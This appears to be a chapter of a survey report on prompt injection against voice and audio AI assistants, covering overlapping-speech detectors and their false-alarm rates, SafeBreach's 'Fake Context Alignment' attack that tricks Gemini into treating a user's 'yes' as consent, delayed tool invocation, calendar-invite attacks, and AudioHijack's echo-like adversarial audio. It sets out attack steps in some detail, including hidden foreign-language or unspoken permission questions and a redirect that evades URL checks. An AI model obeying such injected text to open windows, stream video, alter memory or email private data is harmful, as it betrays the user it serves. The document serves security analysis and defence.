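A much simpler defence is to tell the model to be careful. Liu and colleagues tested two versions on Qwen3-Omni-Flash, a "sandwich" defence and an explicit warning. In text systems, a sandwich defence repeats the original instructions after the untrusted material, so the model reads them last. Both reduced the attack success rate somewhat, but CADV reduced it further for the attacks they compared. They published this comparison only as a chart, and only for the model that resisted the attacks best relative to its ability,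 so it is weak evidence of how much a warning would help Gemini 3 Pro.

Warnings are weak, according to Liu and colleagues, because they take effect only after the model has taken in the mixed sound. A second reason is probably that the user's task arrives in the same recording as the attack, so the developer cannot repeat it word for word in the prompt and can only write something general in advance. For example, a defensive prompt in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection* (2025) tells the model to identify the main speaker, disregard background sounds and ask for clarification when sounds overlap. This is sensible, but a model can follow it only if it can tell speakers apart and uses that information when choosing an action.

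*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) found that current models mostly fail to ignore a bystander's commands. In 400 of its test cases, a user sets the scene and a bystander then speaks a command, which the assistant should ignore. The best of six audio-language models stayed silent in 14% of these cases, and it also missed about half of the commands it was supposed to carry out. Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed silent in 7%. A version of Qwen3-Omni with an added step to work out the source of the speech before acting ignored none of the bystander's commands, although it picked the right tool for 95% of the user's. The voices in these tests didn't overlap, which made the task easier than it would be in a concurrent injection.

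### False alarms

To measure false positives, Liu and colleagues combined harmless requests with noise from *The Diverse Environments Multi-channel Acoustic Noise Database (DEMAND)*, a collection of recordings from real indoor and outdoor places. They ran 200 requests in each of six settings.

| Background | False alarms in 200 requests | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Station | 0 | 0% |
| Street traffic | 1 | 0.5% |
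| Bus | 2 | 1% |
| Park | 3 | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 28 | 14% |
| Meeting | 70 | 35% |

The amount of speech in the background matters far more than the amount of noise. Loud street traffic doesn't produce a transcript. The meeting recording comes from a small room where several people were talking at once. CADV can't detect that they were talking to each other, and it has no stored recording of the user's voice to compare with theirs.

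None of the six settings is a living room with the television on, where many smart speakers are used in the evening. Television includes other people speaking in complete sentences, so the false positive rate there is probably closer to the cafeteria's than to the park's.

These samples are also small for a product that would check every request. Zero false alarms in 200 requests is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%, so the test can't reliably distinguish the false alarm rate at the station from the rate in the park. When attacks are rare, even small differences in this rate strongly affect how likely an alarm is to be real.

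### How many alarms are real

The share of alarms that are real depends on three numbers: the share of requests that attackers target (p), the share of attacks that the detector catches (d) and the false positive rate (f). By Bayes' rule:

share of alarms that are real = d·p / (d·p + f·(1 − p))

Nobody seems to have published figures on how often attackers inject commands into real voice sessions, so any value of p is an assumption. This example assumes that attackers target 100 of 100,000 requests, which is almost certainly far too many. It also assumes that the detector catches 80% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 1.5%, as CADV had in the park. The detector would then catch 80 attacks and raise about 1,499 false alarms among the 99,900 harmless requests, so only about 5% of its 1,579 alarms would be real.

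At the meeting room's 35% false-alarm rate, the detector still catches 80 attacks but raises 34,965 false alarms, so about one alarm in 438 (0.2%) is real. If attacks are rarer than one request in a thousand, the share of real alarms is even smaller.

For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. Confirming a rate that low would take far more than 200 recordings. Even if the detector raised no false alarms, a tester would have to run roughly 3,700 harmless requests through it to be reasonably confident that its rate was that low.

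A detector can be useful even when most of its alarms are false, as airport scanners are. Its usefulness depends on how much each false alarm disrupts the user, and CADV's false alarms are disruptive because its rule blocks the request. At a false alarm rate of 1.5%, a person who makes ten requests a day would lose about one a week, which many people would put up with, since voice assistants already fail more often than that. At 35%, the same person would lose three or four a day and would probably switch the detector off.

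### Asking the user, and copied voices

Liu and colleagues suggest that in crowded places the assistant could respond to an alarm by asking whether the user really requested the action. After a false alarm, the user would then have to answer one question instead of losing the request. The researchers warn that this is still a real burden on the user. Under the assumptions above, the assistant would ask about 20 questions for every attack it caught.

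Naming the action in the question would also have alerted the user to the attack in the phone case before the message went out, even if the injected sound was inaudible. But users who answer "yes" to 19 pointless questions may well answer "yes" to the twentieth, and a spoken answer comes through the same microphone that the attacker is using.

A question can help only if CADV raises an alarm, and it may not do so when the attacker uses the user's own voice. Liu and colleagues list replayed recordings and high-quality voice clones among its limits. Both defeat the voice test because they make the embeddings of the two tracks similar. An attacker close enough to play a command can often record the user too, and Li and colleagues had already used a replayed recording of the user in one version of VRIFLE. The average of 13.9% doesn't cover such attacks, because none of the ten attacks in the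 benchmark copies the user's voice. Liu and colleagues leave tests against replay and cloning to future work.

In such a case the assistant would need evidence other than how the voice sounds. It could use the direction of the sound, because a replayed voice still comes from wherever the loudspeaker is. Many phones and smart speakers have several microphones, but CADV uses a single channel and so discards this information.

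### Other detectors for overlapping speech

*A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition* (Mei, Xu and Long, 2026) addresses the same problem with a model that is given the wake word as text, finds where somebody says it in the recording, and transcribes only what that person says next. If the command comes from somebody else, the model outputs a rejection instead of a transcript. Like CADV, it needs no stored recording of the user. But it doesn't treat other people's speech as a reason to block the request, as CADV does, so the assistant can still carry out the user's command while the household talks in the background.

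The researchers tested CADV on 1,838 household recordings with appliance noise, music and up to two people talking at once. It rejected 91.56% of commands from the wrong person and wrongly refused 9.46% of genuine ones. They also tested a simpler system, which is the closest thing to an independent check of CADV's voice test. This system also uses CAM++ and accepts a command only if the voice is similar enough to the one that said the wake word. It rejected 89.66% of the wrong person's commands but refused 27.05% of genuine ones, even though the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on those same recordings. They attribute this to the wake word, which they say is too short and noisy to give a reliable embedding. CADV compares longer stretches of speech, but these come from a separation network that can leave traces of one voice in the other.

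The model's false refusals depend heavily on the setting, as CADV's false alarms do. It refused only 0.30% of genuine requests in a second set of 2,991 real recordings, which included fan noise and other sounds but did not test other people's commands. Its reliance on the wake word is a bigger problem for an open session, because follow-up listening exists so that people don't have to repeat it. An assistant would have to keep the voice from the first request and use it for the later ones, which Mei and colleagues did not test. They tested ordinary interfering speech, but not commands that an attacker had disguised.

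Training the assistant's own model is another option. Zhang, Hu and Sun fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni on examples of users and bystanders, and it then ignored 73 of 80 bystander commands and chose the correct tool for all 80 of the user's nearby commands. Its apparent advantage over CADV came partly from learning to ignore distant speech instead of other people's speech, since the bystander in the test was always farther away than the user. When the researchers moved the bystander close to the microphone, the model ignored only 35% to 50% of the commands, depending on whether there was a pause before them. Training on a better mix of distances raised this to between 66% and 83%, but made the model slightly worse on the original test. It would be weakest against an attacker half a metre away, as in Liu and colleagues' angle test.

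A detector can also check what is said, regardless of who says it. In *Speech-Audio Compositional Attacks on Multimodal LLMs and Their Defense with SALMONN-Guard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a separate model, SALMONN-Guard, to spot harmful content in complex audio, including harmful speech that overlaps with harmless speech. It missed 12.93% of the overlapping attacks, while the model it was built from missed nearly all of them, and it raised no false alarms on 400 harmless recordings. It should raise few false alarms when coworkers chat in a meeting, because their conversation is rarely dangerous. But a request to unlock a door or share a location rarely sounds dangerous either. SALMONN-Guard might therefore catch an injected command to steal passwords, but would probably miss the one that worked on the Doubao phone.

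Companies and researchers also work on overlapping voices outside security, because background speech makes an assistant stop talking at the wrong moment. *FireRedChat* (2025) describes a system that uses an embedding of the main speaker to pick out that person's speech as it arrives, without waiting for the end of the sentence. A full-duplex assistant needs this speed, but Liu and colleagues tested CADV only on finished recordings. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) measures how well filters that isolate the caller's voice work on phone calls with AI agents. With another voice on the line, the agent paused by mistake 9.35 times per minute without a filter, and 1.47 or 2.53 times with two of the filters. This helps ordinary callers, but other voices still caused most of the remaining errors, and a single error may be enough for an attacker.

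ByteDance's *Introducing Seed Full-Duplex Speech LLM* (2026) announced Seeduplex, a successor to Doubao's earlier speech model, and advertised its robust suppression of interference. *μ-Bench* (2026), which tests voice agents shared by several people, includes a later version, Seeduplex 3.0. The software that runs the tools in such systems accepts whatever name the agent gives for the person making a request, without checking the voice. An agent can therefore complete a task using the wrong person's permissions. When the researchers stopped giving credit for such cases, the scores of all four tool-using agents fell by 11 to 24 percentage points. Seeduplex 3.0 fell the most, from 50% to 26%. Nobody was attacking the agents, and everyone in the sessions was supposed to be there.

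## A spoken "yes" taken as consent: Gemini and phone notifications

In June 2026, the security company SafeBreach published an attack that would work even if the assistant recognised its user's voice perfectly, because only the user speaks. The owner of an Android phone asks Gemini to read out new notifications. One is a message from an attacker that contains instructions for the assistant. Gemini finishes with a harmless question, the owner says "yes", and Gemini takes this as consent to open a window in the owner's home.

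Or Yair, who leads a research team at SafeBreach, describes the attack in the company's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026). The attack relies on Utilities, a feature that lets Gemini read notifications and reply to them. The text of a notification comes from whoever sent the message, so an attacker can reach the model through any app that displays notifications on the phone, including WhatsApp, Slack, Signal, Instagram and plain SMS. The attacker doesn't have to be near the phone or install anything on it. Gemini lacks this feature on iPhones and on the web, as The Hacker News points out, so the attack works only on Android.

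### Delayed tool invocation

The idea of letting the user's reply trigger the action comes from Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who writes the blog Embrace The Red. In November 2023 he tested Bard, as Google then called Gemini, and found that Google had already prepared for prompt injection. The blog's *Google Gemini* post reports that an injected instruction could make the assistant search for flights or hotels, but could not make it open the user's mail or documents in the same turn.

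Rehberger got around this by waiting one turn. He sent an email containing an instruction for Gemini to follow later. When the user asked for a summary of the email, the instruction became part of the conversation, but Gemini didn't act on it yet. The user's next request, whatever it was about, triggered the instruction, and Gemini fetched a document from the user's Google Drive. This technique is called delayed tool invocation because the attacker's text makes the action wait for a later, harmless message from the user. It worked because Google's restriction covered only the turn in which the untrusted text arrived, and by the next turn the newest input had come from the user.

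The damage was limited at the time. Gemini could bring a private document into the chat, but Google had already closed a route an attacker might have used to extract it. Rehberger warned that the technique would become much more serious once Gemini had tools that could write or post things.

His next demonstration used a tool of that kind. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, the user uploads a document about Albert Einstein and asks for a summary. Gemini ends the summary by asking whether the user would like to learn more. When the user says yes, Gemini stores several false facts in its long-term memory, including that the user is 102 years old. Rehberger reported this in December 2024, and Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. He recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before using any sensitive tool once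 untrusted text has entered a conversation. SafeBreach's later attack fakes this kind of confirmation.

### "Invitation Is All You Need"

By 2025 Gemini could operate lights, boilers and motorised windows through Google Home, and could open other apps on an Android phone. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) used delayed tool invocation to reach these tools through a calendar invitation. The attacker needed only the victim's email address and wrote the instructions into the event's title. Gemini read the title when the user asked about upcoming meetings, and opened the windows when the user then thanked it.

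Gemini's design should have made this difficult. A central model planned each task and handed parts of it to specialised agents, such as one for the calendar and another for the home. The calendar agent could not start the home agent, and each agent's working material stayed private. But each agent had to report its results to the central model, and here the results included the event's title. The instruction therefore reached the one component allowed to start any agent.

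Nassi and colleagues present 14 scenarios, including spam, phishing, reading out abusive text, deleting calendar events, leaking email subjects and streaming the user's video over Zoom. They rely on Rehberger's demonstration for false memories, and they seem to describe the last scenario, a worm that spreads by email, without demonstrating it. They rate 73% of the threats as high to critical, although their list gives that rating to ten of the 14, or 71%. The ratings combine an attack's potential harm with its likelihood. They score likelihood mostly by how little equipment, skill and preparation an attack needs, so an attack rated "very likely" is one that is easy to attempt. The researchers used only their own accounts and don't report how often each attack worked.

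They told Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement that June, Google said it had introduced more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and classifiers to detect injected instructions.

The paper by Nassi and colleagues also estimated that a combination of defences would reduce the risk to between very low and medium. They thought an attacker would need real expertise in AI, a cluster of specialised processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and months of preparation to get past the combination. Yair, one of the three authors, had a new attack ready to report that August, and his account of it mentions only trial and error. Google may not have adopted the whole combination, so the forecast could still be right about the defences it covered, but it was too optimistic as a guide to what an attacker would need against the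 product people were using.

### How Gemini interpreted a "yes"

Yair first tried ordinary delayed tool invocation through notifications, and Gemini refused every time. He then tested what the new rule allowed. Gemini opened the window when he asked it to directly, and also when the injected text made it ask whether he wanted the window open and he answered "yes".

From this behaviour he inferred that Google's check compares the user's last message with the assistant's last output and decides whether the reply makes sense as permission. Neither of Google's two posts about its defences mentions such a check. The behaviour could come from separate software or from a model that Google had trained to be careful.

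If Yair is right, the rule was a sensible answer to the older attack. When someone says "thanks" after hearing a list of meetings, comparing that reply with Gemini's last output would show that they had not agreed to open a window. But the meaning of "yes" depends on the question before it, so checking a "yes" requires a reliable record of what the assistant asked. The rule apparently relied on the assistant's output, part of which the attacker could write.

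### Fake Context Alignment

Yair's attack puts two questions into Gemini's output, a harmless one and one that asks for permission to do what the attacker wants. The user understands only the harmless question and answers it, but the check matches the answer to the request for permission. Yair calls this Fake Context Alignment because the conversation appears to line up with the action, although the user agreed to something else.

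In one version, Gemini speaks the permission request in a language the user doesn't know, then the harmless question in the user's own language. Yair expects the user to dismiss the foreign words as a glitch. In Endsley's terms, the user perceives the request without comprehending it.

Another version placed the request for permission in the text of certain links, which Gemini displayed but did not read aloud. The user heard only the harmless question and could notice the request only by looking at the phone. Yair then combined the two methods by writing the link text in a foreign language, so even a user who glanced at the screen would have seen a line they could not read.

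In this attack, the assistant correctly attributes the "yes" to the user and is wrong only about what the user agreed to, whereas in concurrent injection it mistakes the attacker's command for the user's. CADV would detect one voice in the recording, and a fingerprint check at the start of the session would confirm the right person. Stronger identification could make it harder for the owner to dispute the action afterwards, since a record of the session would show them approving it in their own voice.

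The assistant had other evidence. It had just read a message from outside, the permission question came from that message, and the user had asked only to hear notifications, which had nothing to do with a window.

### Why speech helps the attacker

Delayed tool invocation needs a second reply from the user. Someone typing to a chatbot may read the summary and close the page, but a voice assistant reopens the microphone after it asks a question, and people tend to answer. The attacker can therefore get another reply by making Gemini ask a question, and can repeat this if the attack needs several steps.

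Planted instructions are also harder to notice in speech than in text. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory, the instruction appeared in the summary, where a careful reader could have found it. A listener cannot scroll back to check an odd sentence, and a driver should not be looking at the screen. SafeBreach points out that people who ask Gemini to read their notifications aloud are more likely to be driving or busy with something else, since anyone with the phone in hand can swipe down to see them. The people most exposed to the silent question are therefore less likely to see it.

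Yair's account of how users would react is plausible, but he did not test it. No study has measured how many drivers would say "yes" after hearing an unexpected sentence in Chinese, or how many would ask Gemini what it had just said. The silent version doesn't depend on users dismissing a strange sentence as a glitch, because they never hear one.

### What Yair made Gemini do

Some of the demonstrated attacks need no "yes", because they change only what Gemini says. An attacker who knows the name of the victim's manager can make Gemini announce a false message from the manager, such as a request to upload documents to a particular folder. An attacker who doesn't know a name can use the injected text to make Gemini attribute the message to the first real sender in the notifications it has already loaded. The attacker can then send the same attack to a very large number of people. A user could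 discover the fraud by opening the messaging app and seeing that the message isn't in the supposed sender's chat, but a driver who trusts the assistant has little reason to check.

For actions that required a tool, Yair used Fake Context Alignment. The table lists what he achieved. The right-hand column is an assessment of what might alert the user; SafeBreach did not test this.

| Demonstrated action | What might alert the user |
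|---|---|
| Open connected windows, or control the boiler or lights | Easy to notice at home; a driver may not find out until later |
| Open a web address, which can reveal the phone's rough location or start a download | The browser appears on the screen |
| Join a Zoom meeting and stream live video | Zoom appears on the screen |
| Save a false name for the user in long-term memory | The name appears in Gemini's saved information, or Gemini uses it later |
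| Schedule a task that reads out recent messages at 8 p.m. every day | The task runs without the user having asked for it |

Opening Zoom required an additional step because Google had begun to check web addresses against its Safe Browsing database, and Gemini refused to open any that the database did not recognise as safe. Yair used an address with a good record that redirected to a link for opening Zoom, and Gemini followed the redirect without asking. For the demonstration, he made the test phone load SafeBreach's own domain from a local server, so the company's real website never redirected anyone. The check covered the original address but not the one it redirected to, which is a separate weakness from how Gemini interpreted a "yes".

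The changes to memory are more worrying than a false name suggests, because Gemini's memory belongs to the user's Google account. A false entry made through a phone can affect later conversations on a computer or a smart speaker. Rehberger had already changed Gemini's memory with an uploaded document, but SafeBreach presents its memory change as new because its own earlier attempts with delayed tool invocation had failed to write to memory or schedule tasks. Google may have tightened the rules between Rehberger's attack and those attempts, or applied different rules to documents and calendar events.

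The daily task could also give the attacker more chances, because the attack begins when Gemini reads a message, and after Yair's change Gemini would read messages every evening without being asked. Somebody would still have to be there to say "yes" to an action that needs permission, but not for a faked message from a colleague.

### Disclosure and evidence of real attacks

SafeBreach reported the attack to Google on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had stopped both the injected notifications and the delayed actions. Google made the change on its servers, so users did not have to update anything. SafeBreach published the details on 3 June 2026.

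SafeBreach gives no success rate for Fake Context Alignment. The only rate it reports is that the older technique was refused 100% of the time, and it doesn't say over how many attempts. The videos and descriptions show that each action was possible on a real phone, but not how often the attack worked, so a comparison with the rates that Liu and colleagues measured for spoken injections would mean little.

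The Hacker News reports no evidence that anyone used the technique against real victims. *Malicious WhatsApp, Slack Alerts Could Have Exposed Millions of Android Users* (Jungco, 2026) attributes the same finding to the researchers, although SafeBreach's post doesn't address the question. It is unclear how hard anyone looked. Google would be in the best position to search for such messages, but neither Google nor SafeBreach describes a search. A victim whose window opened might also have blamed a faulty smart-home device.

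OECD's *Google Gemini AI Vulnerability Exploited via Malicious Notifications on Android* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI incidents and hazards, nevertheless classifies the case as an incident. The AI-generated explanation cites the demonstrations and the risk of harm, but names no victims. Anyone using the database's incident count to estimate how often such attacks happen would therefore include at least one demonstration by researchers.

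### Google's layers of defence

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes five measures around the model:

- **Content classifiers** look for malicious instructions in emails, files and other material, and remove what they find before Gemini answers.
- **Security reminders** placed around the material tell the model to stick to the user's task.
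- **Link and image controls** remove suspicious web addresses and block external images that could carry data out.
- **Confirmations** require the user's approval for risky operations, such as deleting calendar events.
- **Notices** tell the user when Google has blocked something, with a link to an explanation.

Google also trains the model itself to ignore injected instructions. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that the automated attacks it uses to find weaknesses in Gemini helped make the 2.5 models considerably more resistant. Nassi and colleagues found that the five measures were either ineffective or not yet in place during their calendar attacks.

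Layered defenses help when an attack that gets through one layer still has to defeat the others. Fake Context Alignment let the attacker use one of the layers. Google had responded to the calendar attacks partly by asking for more confirmations, and Yair's method produced a confirmation that the system accepted as genuine. This even gave access to memory and scheduled tasks, which SafeBreach's earlier attempts had failed to reach.

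In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes for Google's security team that prompt injection is not something "you 'solve' and move on". The team collects attacks from its own testers, outside researchers and public reports. It then generates variants of each attack, retrains its classifiers on some and tests them on others. In urgent cases it can immediately change fixed rules, such as which tools may follow one another. Gavish describes tests that compare attacks with and without a given defence but doesn't publish their results. The only performance figure in the post is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, from which readers can infer little about how many attacks still succeed.

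### Whether a classifier repairs the mismatch

If the classifier removes the attacker's message, Gemini never asks the hidden question, so the user's "yes" has nothing to authorise. The classifier can also stop the faked messages from contacts, which a better consent check could not stop because they don't ask for consent. Since Google trains on variants, the improvement probably covers more than the exact messages Yair sent.

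But the mismatch may still be there when the classifier misses a message. Google confirmed that its classifier stopped the reported attacks, and it probably stops similar ones too. Neither Google nor SafeBreach says that Google changed how Gemini interprets a "yes", which the attacks exploited, or that Gemini now reads the hidden link text aloud, though Google may have made such changes without announcing them.

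Injected commands are also hard to detect in personal messages because people constantly send each other requests. A partner might ordinarily write, "Can you open the bedroom window?" The classifier has to determine whether a sentence is addressed to the person or the assistant, and an attacker can choose wording that makes this hard. As with CADV, a stricter setting would catch more attacks but also withhold more genuine messages, and Google gives no figure for either kind of error.

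In January 2026 the security company Miggo described another attack on Gemini, a calendar invitation that could leak private information about a user's meetings. TechBriefly's *Google patches critical Gemini flaw that turned invites into attack vectors* (2026) reports that Google used a separate model to detect malicious instructions, and that Miggo's text passed because it looked safe. According to Android Authority, the attack worked despite the changes Google had made after SafeBreach's calendar research, and Google then added further protections. The case shows a weakness that more training on known attacks may not remove, but it doesn't prove that the improved classifier failed, because it is unclear whether Miggo ran its test before or after the November improvement. The abstract of Rehberger's talk *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026) also describes methods that bypass existing defences,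 including delayed tool invocation, and names Gemini among the targets.

SafeBreach blames the design, in which one model receives both the user's words and material from elsewhere. That does explain why prompt injection keeps returning, but Google could fix this particular mismatch without redesigning the model. The check could count only the words that Gemini spoke, which would stop the silent-link attack but not the foreign-language one. It could also reject a permission question in any language the user has not chosen, and make Gemini ask again when a single "yes" follows two questions. Even then, an attacker could make Gemini ask plainly whether to open the window, as Yair did in his early tests, and hope that a distracted driver agrees. It would be safer for ordinary software to write the question from the pending tool call, so that text from a message could not shape it.

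Google already checks actions more directly in a product for businesses. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* describes how the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform compares each proposed tool call with the user's intent, and with rules written in plain language, before the call runs. A request to hear notifications gives no reason to open a window, so this comparison might have stopped Yair's attack on the phone, but only if it inferred the user's intent from that request alone. If it also accepted the later "yes" as evidence of intent, the attacker could fool it in the same way.

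Users cannot change how Gemini interprets their answers, but they can keep their messages away from it. According to The Hacker News, they can either disconnect Utilities in Gemini's Connected Apps settings or turn off the Google app's permission to read and control notifications. Either change also stops Gemini from reading messages aloud to drivers.

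## Recordings that carry hidden instructions: AudioHijack

Google's classifier could find the instructions in the notification attack because they were ordinary text, but AudioHijack hides its instructions in sound, so there is no text to find. The attacker slightly alters the sound of a song, podcast or meeting recording without adding a spoken command. When the user gives the recording to an assistant and asks something ordinary about it, such as the name of the song, the assistant does what the attacker chose, regardless of what the user asked.

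Meng Chen, a doctoral student at Zhejiang University in China, and four colleagues presented AudioHijack at a security conference in May 2026. Their paper, *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, reports tests on 13 audio-language models and on three that Microsoft and the French company Mistral AI offer commercially. In 2023, Eugene Bagdasaryan and colleagues had shown on two models that an altered sound could plant an instruction in a model's reply, but people could hear the alteration. Chen and colleagues wanted an alteration that listeners wouldn't notice and that would work without the attacker knowing the user's question.

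### What the attacker needs

The attacker can change the recording but cannot see or change what the user says or types. Chen and colleagues describe several ways an altered recording could reach an assistant. A user might upload it or point the assistant to a video. In an online meeting, a participant could send altered sound to the assistant taking notes. An agent that works through WhatsApp or Slack might fetch a clip by itself, and there may be nobody present to notice.

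The attacker also needs the model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine how it responds. With the weights, the attacker can calculate how a tiny change in the sound will change the reply. The weights of a closely related model can be enough, but Chen and colleagues found that the attack does not carry over well from one family of models to another. Concurrent injection does not require the weights, but the attacker has to keep the user from noticing a spoken command.

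Many companies publish the weights of some of their models, so this condition is easier to meet than it sounds. It still gives the best-known assistants some protection, because OpenAI, Google and Apple do not publish the weights of the models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Siri. Google publishes the weights of Gemma 3n, one of the 13 models in the study, but the researchers did not test whether a recording made for Gemma 3n also works on Gemini.

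An attacker who has the weights can prepare the sound quickly. AI Nexus Daily's *Voice AI Systems Are Vulnerable to Hidden Audio Attacks* (2026), a reprint of an IEEE Spectrum article, quotes Chen as saying that preparation takes half an hour and that the attacker can then use the sound at any time.

### How a sound can steer the reply

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it, including what the model has already written. AudioHijack exploits this by making the model start its reply with words the attacker chose, such as an agreement to download a file. The model then continues from those words as though the user had asked for the download, and issues the tool call.

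The instruction therefore first appears as words in the model's output. A transcript of the recording would look normal, and CADV would have no injected speech to detect.

The attacker's main difficulty is that the user's request also influences the reply. For each new token it writes, the model uses a mechanism called attention to give every earlier token a weight, and tokens with larger weights have more influence. The weights add up to a fixed total, so more weight on the request leaves less for the recording. Chen and colleagues found that, in attacks that had failed with a new request, most of the weight had gone to the request.

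They dealt with this by preparing each recording against many different requests, so that it could not depend on any particular one, and by favouring alterations that drew more of the model's attention to the recording. On Mistral's Voxtral-Mini, recordings prepared for a single pair of requests worked on only 18% to 65% of new ones, depending on what the attacker wanted, while those prepared for many requests worked on more than 77%. Drawing more attention to the recording raised the success rate by 11 to 33 percentage points for the first kind and 1 to 14 for the second, so the variety of requests probably accounted for most of the improvement.

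Attention to the recording also rose during preparation when the researchers were not trying to increase it. This suggests that the attack depends on the increase, so an attacker cannot avoid detection just by leaving it out.

### Why the alteration resembles room echo

The obvious way to alter a recording is to add a faint noise to it. If x(t) is the original sound and δ(t) the noise, the altered recording is

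x′(t) = x(t) + δ(t)

A noise strong enough to control the reply tends to be audible, often as an electronic hiss. Chen and colleagues instead imitate what a room does to sound. Walls send back weaker copies of a sound slightly later than the original, and the listener hears them all together:

x′(t) = Σ k(s) · x(t − s)

Here k(s) is the strength of the copy that arrives after a delay of s. The researchers start from the echo of a real room and vary it over the course of the recording, keeping it close to what a room could produce. All the altered sound comes from the original, so the result sounds like the same singer or speaker in a slightly echoing room.

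In the paper's measurements on speech, the difference between the recording altered by the echo method and its reference had about 1/850 of the recording's power, compared with about 1/160 for the better of two methods that add noise. On a standard estimate of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5, the echo method scored 3.16 and the better noise method scored 2.23. The changes were also well hidden in music, probably because music often already contains echo.

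But for the echo method, the researchers compared the altered recording with a version to which they had already added ordinary echo. The figures therefore show that an altered recording sounds much like an echoing one. They don't measure how different it sounds from the original, and somebody who knows the song might notice. The researchers also didn't use human listeners, so the evidence does not support Futurism's description of the sound as completely undetectable to the human ear.

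The attack may not need to be that quiet. In Endsley's terms, a user who hears the echo has perceived a sign of the attack but has almost no chance of comprehending it, because recordings made in echoing rooms are common.

### Results on the 13 models

All 13 models are fairly small, with two to nine billion weights each. The researchers tested ten target replies on each model, trying each reply with 100 requests they had not used to prepare the recordings, for 13,000 trials in all. The target replies covered five kinds of misbehaviour: claiming to hear nothing, refusing the request, stating a falsehood, passing on a phishing link and taking on a strange persona. Three other language models judged whether each response showed the intended behaviour. Average success rates for the five kinds ranged from 84% to 94%.

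Three of the models could also call tools. Chen and colleagues tested recordings designed to make these models search the web, download a file, or read the user's calendar and email the contents to the attacker. Average success across the three models ranged from 79% for the calendar theft to 96% for one version of the web search. These two averages are the ends of the range that Chen and colleagues give as their overall result, but success rates for individual models fell well outside it.

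SpeechGPT, for example, resisted the attacks much better than the other models did, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. It converts all sound into a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, whereas two similar models use more than 16,300. Chen and colleagues think the small vocabulary gives an attacker fewer fine changes to work with. It presumably also gives the model less detail for understanding its user, so few developers would copy it for security.

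The attack was less effective in longer recordings. Success on Gemma 3n fell to 58% when the researchers altered 15 seconds of a ten-minute clip, but rose back to 89% when they altered 30 seconds. An attacker could therefore hide the alteration in a short part of a long podcast.

### What the user could notice

For five of the six goals, the attack happens in the reply, which the user hears or reads. A person who asks for a song title and gets a phishing link, or an answer in the voice of a pirate, knows something is wrong. An assistant that says it cannot hear the recording arouses much less suspicion, because assistants often fail this way.

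Tool misuse could be harder to notice. In some tests the model's reply began with a sentence agreeing to the attacker's task, which the user might hear. In others the reply was just the finished tool call, which a product would normally pass to other software without reading it aloud. The second version also worked better on average, with 93% success against 84% for file downloads. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), a study of text-based agents, criticises current benchmarks for measuring whether an injected action ran but not whether the final reply would reveal it. The same criticism applies to Chen and colleagues, who counted successful tool calls but did not examine what the assistant told the user afterwards.

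In the calendar test, Voxtral-Mini produced the attacker's words in 89% of trials but completed the theft in only 59%, compared with 95% for Ultravox-v5 and 83% for Microsoft's Phi-4-Multimodal. The researchers looked into the gap and found that Voxtral-Mini often asked for confirmation before sending the email, which gave the user a warning.

The test counted those cases as failed attacks because no user was there to answer. A real user might have said "yes", as people were expected to do in the Gemini attack. But most people who had only asked the assistant to describe a piece of music would find a question about emailing a calendar odd, and the question would come before the email was sent. The protection is still unreliable, because the hijacked model itself decided whether to ask.

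### The commercial models

Chen and colleagues then took recordings they had prepared on published versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral-Mini and sent them over the internet to three commercial models. Voxtral Small was the hardest target because, although it processes sound the same way as Voxtral-Mini, it uses a different and much larger language model to write its replies.

| What the recording made the model do | Phi-4-Multimodal (Microsoft) | Voxtral Mini (Mistral) | Voxtral Small (Mistral) |
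|---|---|---|---|
| Claim to hear nothing | 88% | 97% | 57% |
| Refuse the request | 98% | 93% | 65% |
| State a falsehood | 83% | 55% | 37% |
| Pass on a phishing link | 67% | 52% | 14% |
| Take on a persona | 53% | 71% | 55% |
| Misuse a tool | 58% | 65% | 41% |

The 41% for tool misuse on Voxtral Small is probably the most worrying result, because it means an attacker can sometimes succeed without the target model's exact weights. Phishing links transferred poorly. Unlike a refusal, which can take many forms, a link has to be correct to the last character.

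These percentages overstate how often a new attack would work. For each goal, the researchers selected 50 trials that had already succeeded on their own copy of a model and repeated them on the commercial one. Each trial pairs a recording with a particular user's request, and a real attacker can choose the recording but not the request.

Chen and colleagues also tested less of a product than the phrase "commercial voice agents" suggests. They themselves supplied the tool definitions, and they sent their audio directly to the model. They acknowledge that they did not test complete platforms or devices, such as phones and smart speakers.

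The researchers reported the problem to Mistral and Microsoft. Mistral did not respond to IEEE Spectrum's request for comment, according to Futurism. Microsoft thanked the researchers and said the study tested controlled, direct interactions with the model, whereas in practice developers often build models into applications. The company said it offers developers tools and guidance for adding further protection.

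Microsoft is right about what the study tested. An application that asked for approval before every email would have stopped some of these attacks, or at least given the user a chance to. But Microsoft's reply leaves the problem to developers. In the part that Futurism quotes, Microsoft mentions no change to the model itself and doesn't say which of the additional protections would work against an altered recording.

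### Defences that work from outside the model

Since nobody had built a defence for this particular attack, Chen and colleagues adapted several from text systems and speech recognition.

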